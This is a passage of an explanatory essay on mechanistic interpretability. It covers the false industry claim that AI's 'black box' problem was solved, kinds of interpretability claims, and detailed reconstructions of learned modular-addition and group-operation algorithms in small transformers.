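# When is a neural network no longer a black box? Identifying learned algorithms in small models and large ones

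## What it means to say that a model is not a black box

A neural network is a program that works by arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers, its weights. A training process adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well on examples, and the finished network can translate a sentence or recognise a face although no programmer specified how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks do such things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. An algorithm, in this sense, is a step-by-step procedure that can be stated without mentioning individual weights, and a learned algorithm is one that a trained network carries out. Researchers have reported finding learned algorithms in a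 number of networks, most of them small. Such findings can easily lead to the claim that the network is no longer a black box.

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told policymakers that although advocates of AI safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The sentence appeared first in a letter to President Biden signed by, among others, Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. It appeared later in the firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a committee of the House of Lords. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to the US Senate on 6 December, writing in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

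Casado needed this claim to defend open-source AI. He argued that open code is safer because thousands of people read each line and find the flaws. That argument fails for neural networks if the readers cannot make sense of what they read. Casado addressed this problem in half a sentence about recent advances, without naming any advance or citing any work.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, strongly rejected the claim. In *EIS XIII*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scasper (2024) had suggested that Anthropic's publicity for its interpretability research helped cause the misconception. Nanda replied under the post that the firm was "making bald faced lies to major governments" and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against building superhuman AI,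 also quotes him: "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false." According to the same page, Casado acknowledged when pressed that the statement was untrue, and Carmack said that he had not proofread what he signed and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". The campaign is not neutral, but a commenter under scasper's post also reports both concessions. The campaign knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

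A little over a year after the letter, Nanda and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities joined Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues in writing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long survey of what the field had yet to solve. So the claim was false. It is less obvious what would have made it true, partly because people use "black box" for quite different complaints.

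### Three complaints under one name

Sometimes people call a model a black box because the company that owns it keeps the weights private. Stability AI's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* uses the phrase this way when it offers small open models as an alternative to "black box technology owned and operated by Big Tech firms". A model is no longer a black box in this sense once the company publishes the weights.

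Sometimes the complaint that a model is a black box comes from someone it has judged, such as a rejected loan applicant who cannot get a usable reason from the bank. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, recalls that AI ethics advocates meant this years ago, when they wanted to know what data and rules lay behind automated decisions. He distinguishes this transparency from interpretability. A company could disclose its training data, its assessment criteria and the standing instructions it gives a model, which he describes as design decisions and not mysteries. He is right to separate the two. A bank can give an applicant an honest and useful reason even if nobody understands the network's arithmetic, and explaining that arithmetic perfectly might not help the applicant.

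The remaining complaint applies even to open models. Anyone can download one, read every weight, record every intermediate number as it runs, and still have no idea how it gets from question to answer. In an interview with Lawfare, the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson attributed this to how models are made, which he compared to growing something rather than engineering it. He said you can train a horse and ride it and still not be sure why it has stopped. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that models were inscrutable in this way, and he credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand how they work.

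Casado's statement combined two complaints, that models are secret and that nobody understands them. Open release addresses the secrecy, but he wrote as if it addressed both. Interpretability research is about the lack of understanding, and from here on a black box is a system whose computation nobody can explain, even if its weights are fully visible.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are many of the small networks that researchers reverse-engineer. A few terms are enough to understand most of what follows.

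Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, change with each input. A transformer first splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it looks up in a table. The network also encodes each token's position.

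From then on the network keeps one running vector for each position in the text, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does this to the stream $x$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x).$$

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position $i$ it scores every position $j$ that it may draw on, turns the scores into proportions $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and adds a weighted average to the stream at $i$:

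$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j.$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ consist of weights and determine what the head copies and in what form. Further weights determine the scores.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

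After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible output. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, giving output $k$ with logit $z_k$ the probability $e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and measures how strongly the network favours one answer over the other.

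Because each attention head and MLP layer adds its own term to a shared vector, researchers can replace a single term and let the rest of the network run as usual. Replacing a term with zero, its average, or its value on another input is called ablation.

A network's parts are not labelled, so researchers search its activations for features, which are directions or patterns that stand for some property of the input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of a curve detector in an image classifier. They note that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpreting a network one neuron at a time tends to fail.

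Suppose someone trains a small transformer to output "yes" if a number from 1 to 999, written with three digits, is a multiple of nine. One way to do this is to add the digits. An attention head at the last position could give the three digits equal weight, so that the term it adds to the residual stream is proportional to their sum. The MLP layer could then raise the logit for "yes" when the sum is 9, 18 or 27. The digits of 738 add up to 18, so the network would output "yes".

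### Function, algorithm, components

We might know three different things about this network. The first is what it computes, which is "yes" for multiples of nine and "no" for everything else. The second is its algorithm, which is to add the digits and check the total. The third is which heads and neurons carry out that algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr drew much the same distinction for human vision, and it matters here because knowing one of these things does not tell us the others.

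Knowing which function a network computes does not reveal which algorithm it uses. If a network identifies multiples of nine among the numbers from 1 to 999, a researcher could test every input and find every answer correct. The network might still have stored a list of the 111 multiples instead of adding digits. Knowing which components matter can be just as uninformative. A researcher may know for certain that the network fails without a particular attention head and have no idea what the head contributes.

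People can disagree even about what counts as "the algorithm". Adding the digits of 738 one at a time gives running totals of 7, 10 and 18. Long division by nine gives remainders of 7, 1 and 0, which are the same totals with multiples of nine subtracted. Whether these are two algorithms or two descriptions of one depends on how fine a description one wants, so anyone who says that a network uses one and not the other should say which differences count.

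A description can also be true but explain very little because it is at the wrong level. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and a correct answer in terms of quantum fields wouldn't help them. The equations above are a bit like that answer, because they hold for every transformer, including one that adds digits and one that has memorised a list. Salvaggio's remark that "we know how LLMs work", since they associate words in a vast vector space, is also true, but it doesn't distinguish one model's way of doing a task from another's. He himself grants that nobody knows how the networks process the mathematics.

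There may also be no description at the right level. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers are only assuming that AI reasoning consists of specific processes a person could grasp, and that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for anyone to understand. This is not a concern for a network that tests for multiples of nine, but it is a serious possibility for a large language model. Even within one model, a compact procedure may well explain one behaviour while nothing shorter than the weights themselves explains another.

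### How much is someone claiming?

Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recommends judging the field claim by claim instead of dismissing it whole. The advice applies equally to enthusiasts, and following it requires knowing what kind of claim is being made, since "we found the mechanism" can mean several things. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour.

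| Claim | In the network that tests for multiples of nine | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This component matters | The head at the last position affects the answer | Ablating the head leaves the answers as they were |
| This circuit suffices for the behaviour | That head and twelve neurons produce the answers | With everything else ablated, the answers go wrong |
| This is the algorithm | The network adds the digits and checks the total | Putting the total for 737 into a run on 738 fails to turn "yes" into "no" |
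| This is the whole of what the model does on this task | It adds digits and does nothing else that affects the answer | Some part outside the account changes the answer on some of the 999 inputs |
| Other models do the same | Networks trained afresh on the task also add digits | A freshly trained network gets the answers from a stored list |

Evidence for the weakest claim can still be striking. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a demonstration from late 2024 by the research lab Transluce on a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, the model chose 9.11. The researchers looked at which activations were strong as it answered and found that some of them normally appeared with dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses, all settings in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. When they suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. This is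 good evidence that the activations contributed to the mistake, but it does not show how the model compares two decimals when it gets them right.

A sufficient circuit is more informative, because it narrows down where the computation happens. Its faithfulness is a measure of how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. But even a faithful circuit shows only which components are involved and how they connect. Someone can cut the example network down to one head and twelve neurons without noticing that the head's output is a sum.

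Finding an algorithm in a network does not establish that it explains everything the network does. Suppose the network adds digits but has also memorised a few dozen numbers that came up often in training. The claim that it adds digits is then true of most of its answers, but not all. A researcher who checks only typical inputs, or who accepts a formula because it accounts for most of the variation in the logits, will not notice that the explanation is incomplete. Anyone who wants to rule out unwelcome behaviour in a model needs a complete explanation, since the behaviour could come from the part left unexplained.

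Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. It does not require a complete account of any single network, since digit-adding could appear in a hundred networks that each have their own memorised exceptions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that universality, if it holds, may let researchers apply knowledge from toy models to the largest ones. But Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that strategies which had worked on artificially simple research models failed on real language models. That result concerns methods, and does not settle whether the models share algorithms. A large model might use the same algorithm as a small one in a form that tools that worked on the small model cannot detect, or a different algorithm that the same tools find easily.

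Engineers can understand a machine they built themselves more fully than anything in the table describes. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have explained the full meaning of every number in it. Interpretability researchers rarely claim to understand any network that completely, and a claim about one behaviour does not require it.

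Every claim in the table also holds only for a particular behaviour, model and set of inputs, and people most often forget to mention the inputs. Suppose a researcher studies the example network on numbers below 100 and concludes that it says "yes" when the digits add up to nine, with 99 as a memorised exception. This account correctly predicts the network's answer for all of those numbers. But for 189, whose digits add up to 18, it predicts "no", while the network says "yes". In a toy setting, where a small network is trained on one synthetic task, a researcher can often avoid this problem by testing every possible input. This is largely why the most detailed claims to have found a learned algorithm concern tasks such as modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nobody can test every input to a language model, so a claim about one has to describe which inputs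 were tested.

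## Modular addition: an algorithm read from a small transformer

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number called the modulus, so nine plus five is two modulo 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out how it did so.

The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is three tokens, the numbers $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign, and at the equals sign it produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer. Each number is a separate symbol with its own embedding, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. In effect, it has to fill in the other 70% of a 113-by-113 addition table.

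The network had memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes over the training data, but it still did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late, rather sudden improvement grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in small transformers in *Grokking*. On division modulo 97, their network got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest. Of the training techniques they compared, weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight, helped most. A network that has only memorised a list cannot answer new pairs, so by the end of training Nanda's network had to contain something more general.

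### Addition as rotation

If the numbers 0 to 112 are equally spaced around a circle, $a$ is at the angle $2\pi a/113$, and turning from there by the angle for $b$ gives the angle for $a+b$. A full turn ends where it began, so the sum is automatically reduced modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds this way on several circles at once. Each circle has its own frequency $k$, which puts $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

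The embeddings supply the coordinates of both points, which are the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k a$ for the first number and of $w_k b$ for the second. They do so for five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine the coordinates as in the addition formulas of school trigonometry. With $\theta$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\phi$ for the angle $w_k b$, the formulas are:

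$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi,$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi.$$

Since $\theta+\phi$ is $w_k(a+b)$, these are the coordinates of the point for $a+b$. The output layer compares that point with the point for each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

The cosine and sine of $w_k c$ do not depend on the input, so the network can store them in its weights, and this step needs only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum over the five key frequencies:

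$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The arithmetic is easier to follow modulo 7. If $a=3$ and $b=5$, the sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, 3 has an angle of about 154° and 5 has an angle of about 257°. These add up to 411°, which is 51° past a full turn and matches the angle for 1. The candidate 1 therefore scores $\cos 0° = 1$. Its neighbours 0 and 2 are each 51° away and score 0.623.

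| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.377 higher than the closest wrong answers. The other frequencies arrange the numbers around the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency scores much lower at another. With all three frequencies combined, the right answer scores 3.5 higher than every wrong answer.

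A single frequency does far worse modulo 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn of 113. Frequency 35 gives that wrong answer −0.990, but it gives 0.961 to an answer that is off by 16. Frequency 52 gives that second wrong answer −0.65. If the network used all 56 possible frequencies with equal weight, the right answer would score 56 and every other answer −0.5, but it works with only five. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons on the much smaller modulus 23, and its neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies.

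The trigonometric formulas require the network to multiply a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$, but a transformer mostly adds. An attention head can multiply because it scales the vector from each position by the proportion of attention it gives that position. In this network, the proportion each head gives to the first number is approximately one half plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. Two heads apply this proportion to vectors that consist mostly of waves at the same frequency, so their output contains the required products. The other two heads seem only to amplify the waves in the residual stream. The MLP layer does the rest. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this account describes the layer's inputs and outputs but not how it computes one from the other.

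### How strong is the evidence?

Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence, and they do not all support the same claim.

The analysis began with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. The network's embedding table contained only six frequencies in substantial amounts, whereas an arbitrary table would contain all 56 in similar amounts. The attention proportions and the neurons' activations also rose and fell in regular waves as $a$ and $b$ varied. This regularity is unlikely to be an accident, and it suggested which algorithm to look for. But it does not establish that the network uses that algorithm, or even that a given wave affects the output. For example, one of the six frequencies in the embeddings hardly appears in the later parts of the network.

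Evidence about the mechanism comes from the single matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. This description ignores a shortcut around the MLP layer that makes no difference to accuracy. According to the proposed algorithm, the matrix should contain only ten patterns, the cosine and sine of $w_k c$ for each of the five key frequencies. The researchers rebuilt the matrix from those ten patterns with an error of less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm, a measure of its overall size.

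Each pattern reads one particular combination of the neurons, and the algorithm predicts what that combination should be: $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. To measure the fit, the researchers used the fraction of variance explained. If $y$ stands for the actual values, $\bar{y}$ for their average and $\hat{y}$ for the values the formula predicts, it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}.$$

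For the ten combinations it ranged from 93% to 98%. In the trigonometric identity for the cosine at frequency 14, the product of cosines and the product of sines should have equal and opposite coefficients, and the measured ones were 44.6 and −43.6. The final formula, a sum of five cosines with five fitted coefficients, accounted for 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million logits (113 for each pair of inputs).

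This is the best evidence that the network carries out this algorithm, because it matches quantities inside the network to intermediate steps of the calculation. A list of memorised sums would not need to contain $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$. The percentages are harder to interpret, because a wrong formula can also score highly. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from this formula and from a published rival to it, and found that each formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's logits. A score of 95% is only 14 percentage points above that.

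The third line of evidence links parts of the algorithm to individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The other 79 lack a good description. The neurons tied to a single frequency also affected the logits mainly at that frequency. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves at frequency 14.

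Finally, the researchers changed the network and measured its test loss. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so lower is better. A network that assigned all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
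| Keep only what the ten patterns read from the neurons | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the logits with the sum of five cosines | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove what the ten patterns read from the neurons | 5.27 |
| Set the attention heads to zero | 24.3 |

The last row shows only that the attention heads matter, which is the weakest of the claims set out earlier. The evidence for the ten patterns is stronger. Removing the information they capture makes the network do worse than guessing, and keeping only that information makes it do slightly better than the intact network, so the patterns are sufficient at this stage of the computation. Ablating any one of the five key frequencies in the logits also raised the loss considerably, while ablating any other frequency did not raise it.

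Replacing the logits with a formula lowered the network's loss on unseen pairs. The improvement is tiny in absolute terms, since both losses correspond to near-certainty about the right answer. But it means the 5% of variance the formula omits was slightly lowering the probability the network gave to the right answers.

The formula got all of the roughly 8,900 test pairs right, since a single wrong answer would have raised the average loss to nearly $10^{-4}$, more than a thousand times the reported value. It must be right on the training pairs too, because it depends only on $a+b-c$, so it gives the right answer the same lead for every pair. The formula and the network therefore agree on all 12,769 answers.

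As with the multiples of nine, that agreement alone is weak evidence for a particular algorithm, since any formula with its peak in the right place would give the same answers. The case for rotation depends on the intermediate quantities, and the experiments on those left out one direct test. The researchers deleted waves or replaced them with formulas, but they did not copy the waves for one sum into a run on a different pair and check that the answer changed to match.

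Nothing outside the formula changes any of the network's answers, so the formula explains them completely. It explains 95% of the variance in the logits and rather less of the neurons' activity.

### Watching the algorithm form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network relied on, they went back through its training and measured how well it did with only those frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising and did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed, but its answers on the training pairs came to depend more and more on the key frequencies. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution. This supports the explanation, because a description of the finished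 network also accounted for a part of training that the accuracy curve could not explain.

More recent work on networks without attention suggests that the switch from memorising to calculating is less sharp. He et al. also divide training into three stages, but they argue that a network that has memorised its training pairs already contains a distorted version of the wave solution, which weight decay then cleans up. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports on networks that reached an accuracy of only 0.40% because their training labels were so noisy. When the researchers read the positions of the waves from the weights and used them to build idealised networks, accuracy rose to 95.8%. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. If so, anyone who finds the structure of an algorithm in a network's weights still has to check that the network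 can carry it out.

Networks can learn the rotation algorithm without grokking. When Nanda's team trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the networks generalised straight away and still used rotation. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

### Other networks

Nanda and colleagues trained more networks to check that the first result was not a fluke. Four networks that differed only in their random starting weights each used three or four key frequencies, but the set differed between networks. In all four, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than chance, and removing all other frequencies improved it. They also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. They report that every network that was trained with weight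 decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm.

Networks said to use some version of this algorithm vary a good deal, and the 95% for the main network is not typical. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, had just two key frequencies, and the cosine formula explained only 64% of the variance in its logits, although accuracy was above 99.95%. Sager and colleagues got a similar figure, 57%, for their standard network, which had two hidden layers and no attention and added modulo 31. Even so, the fitted formula on its own classified every unseen pair correctly.

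The same experiments separate the algorithm from the components that carry it out. Sager and colleagues varied the rule that updates the weights during training and found waves and rotation in every network that grokked. But by their measure, the work was spread across the equivalent of 154 of 256 neurons under one rule and 254 under another. Diagrams of the important neurons would look quite different for networks trained with these two rules, even if both add by rotation.

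Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that combining rotations is a special case of multiplying matrices. A rotation can be written as a small matrix, and multiplying two such matrices combines the rotations. Matrices can also represent many other operations, including rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the steps matters. The researchers trained a network to combine two rearrangements into one and found, with much the same four kinds of evidence, that it multiplied matrices. Which matrices a network used varied between training runs, as the key frequencies did.

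### A favourable case, and the word "fully"

Modular addition is close to ideal for this kind of work. The researchers could run every input and apply a Fourier transform to the complete table of logits. The mathematics was also familiar, so someone who sees $\cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$ in a set of activations can look up what it equals. If the network had used a method that no mathematician had written down, the same plots might have gone unexplained. The network also does only one thing, so the researchers didn't have to separate the parts that add from parts that do something else. Even with these advantages, Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took significant manual effort.

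In their abstract, Nanda and his co-authors write that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks", and in another version they say they have demonstrated that it is "possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks". These claims differ because every step of an algorithm can be known while some neurons in the network that carries it out remain undescribed. The evidence supports the first claim well, at least for the main network, but not the second if "fully" means that every part has an explanation. Nanda seems to accept this. In a retrospective on *a mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, the forum post about the same work, he calls the work an important proof of concept but concedes that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

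The paper's measures of progress during training apply to one task, and they could not have predicted when the jump in accuracy would come. Nanda and colleagues were unsure whether the approach would scale to large models, or whether all of those models' sophisticated behaviour has an explanation people could understand. They thought it more plausible that researchers would recover fragments of a large model's behaviour and understand them by analogy with smaller models.

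## Clock, pizza or one algorithm: how the account of modular addition changed

Nanda and colleagues trained many networks on modular addition with weight decay, and every one that generalised seemed to add by rotation. In the same year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that a small change to the architecture led to a different algorithm. Other researchers have revised the account several times since, most recently in 2026.

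### Averaging instead of rotating

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Their Model B had ordinary learned attention, like Nanda's network. In Model A, they fixed the attention to give every position the same weight. Model A therefore couldn't use attention to multiply a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$, as Nanda's network did, but it still learned to add perfectly.

The researchers named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and called the one they proposed for Model A the Pizza. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The Clock then adds the angles of the two numbers being added, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle.

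On a clock face with 12 numbers, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The numbers 0 and 1 have the same sum modulo 12, and their midpoint is also at 15°, but close to the edge. The midpoint of 6 and 7, another pair with that sum, is at 195°, on the same line but across the centre. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the line gives the sum modulo 12.

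In symbols, the midpoint for frequency $k$ is

$$\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\cdot\Big(\cos\!\big(w_k(a+b)/2\big),\ \sin\!\big(w_k(a+b)/2\big)\Big).$$

The angle here is half the one the network needs, and the factor in front can be negative, which puts the point on the far side of the centre. Absolute values fix both problems, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. They are also easy for an MLP layer to compute. One neuron outputs $x$ when it is positive, another outputs $-x$ when that is positive, and their sum is $|x|$. The two algorithms therefore give different logits for a candidate answer $c$:

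$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor weakens the Pizza algorithm when two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 12, the numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Their sums are 8 and 10, but nothing computed from the midpoint can distinguish them. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For two numbers 29 apart, the factor at frequency 1 is 0.027, so this frequency contributes almost nothing to the logits.

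Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to test the explanation. When they reduced Model A's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for some values of $a-b$. With three circles it was 91.4%. Each of the three had a partner circle with twice the frequency, where numbers that were nearly opposite on the first circle were close together. With all six circles, Model A's accuracy was 100%. Model B reached 100% with only three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on $a-b$.

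*The Clock and the Pizza* also defines two measures for classifying networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the responses are identical and the score is 100%. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other, so the responses differ. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because constant attention nearly forces Model A to add the embeddings.

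Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. Under the Pizza formula, the difference largely determines this logit, so the score is low. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

When one circle was kept at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula can score this well even if it is wrong, because the two formulas are so similar. Over all pairs, the extra factor in the Pizza formula averages about $2/\pi$ and its square averages about $1/2$, so a Clock formula fitted to perfect Pizza logits would explain $(2/\pi)^2/(1/2)$, or 81%, of their variance. The 99% is stronger evidence for the Pizza formula, particularly together with the failures at the predicted differences.

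The researchers then trained networks with attention partway between constant and learned. As attention became more flexible, the measures switched fairly sharply from Pizza values to Clock values, and wider networks needed more flexible attention to switch. Some networks near the boundary seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles.

The contrast between Clock and Pizza described only a minority of Zhong and colleagues' models. By their strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. The other networks, which they left for later study, had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves.

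### Matrices or positions?

A similar disagreement arose over networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. These rearrangements form a group, which is a set of operations where combining any two gives another member of the set and each can be undone. Addition modulo 113 also forms a group.

Chughtai and colleagues had proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. In it, the network stores a matrix $\rho(a)$ for each operation $a$, multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. The trace is largest when $c$ is the result of combining $a$ and $b$, because the product of the three matrices is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the trace equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the Clock formula.

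They checked seven groups, in both MLPs and transformers, and reported that every network used some version of this algorithm. They distinguished weak universality, in which networks share a family of possible circuits, from strong universality, in which networks learn the same circuits. Their results supported the weak form and contradicted the strong one, because the choice and number of matrices varied between training runs.

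In the network studied most closely, the matrix product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the main group of neurons, while the separate matrices for $a$ and $b$ accounted for 76.7%. Yet ablating the product raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, and ablating the rest made no difference. The output clearly relied on something equal to the matrix product, but this does not establish that the network obtained it by multiplying matrices.

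Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same architecture on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found that the input to each neuron's nonlinear function took only a few values, which depended on simple facts about the rearrangements.

Suppose the network must compute whether object 5 ends up in place 1 after two rearrangements. The first rearrangement moves object 5 to some place $y$, and the second moves whatever is in some place $x$ to place 1. Object 5 therefore ends up in place 1 exactly when $x = y$. In the researchers' example, the neuron receives one number that depends on $x$ (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5) and another that depends on $y$ (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4). These cancel only if $x = y$, so if the neuron is active, object 5 cannot be in place 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases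 where the total is negative.

There are 25 combinations of object and place, and together they identify every rearrangement of five objects. All the rearrangements that put object 5 in place 1 form a coset, and Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron responded to cosets of some kind. No step in this procedure resembles matrix multiplication. They wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

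Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had overlooked part of the structure. Each four-by-four matrix in Chughtai's account permutes five equally spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Multiplying a point by a matrix therefore amounts to looking up where one of five objects goes, and the same weights fit both descriptions.

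Wu and colleagues also described how an active neuron rules out one combination of object and place, and how the output weights then lower the logits of every answer that contains it. The right answer never contains a ruled-out combination, so it gets the highest logit. This account corrects Chughtai's explanation of how the network reaches its result but keeps the matrices. It also connects the neurons to the logits in a way that holds for the other kinds of coset.

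To compare the explanations, the team used each one to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, but more than half of the networks still lack so strong a guarantee.

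### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to unify the Clock, Pizza and coset accounts. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about splitting a calculation with one modulus into several with smaller moduli.

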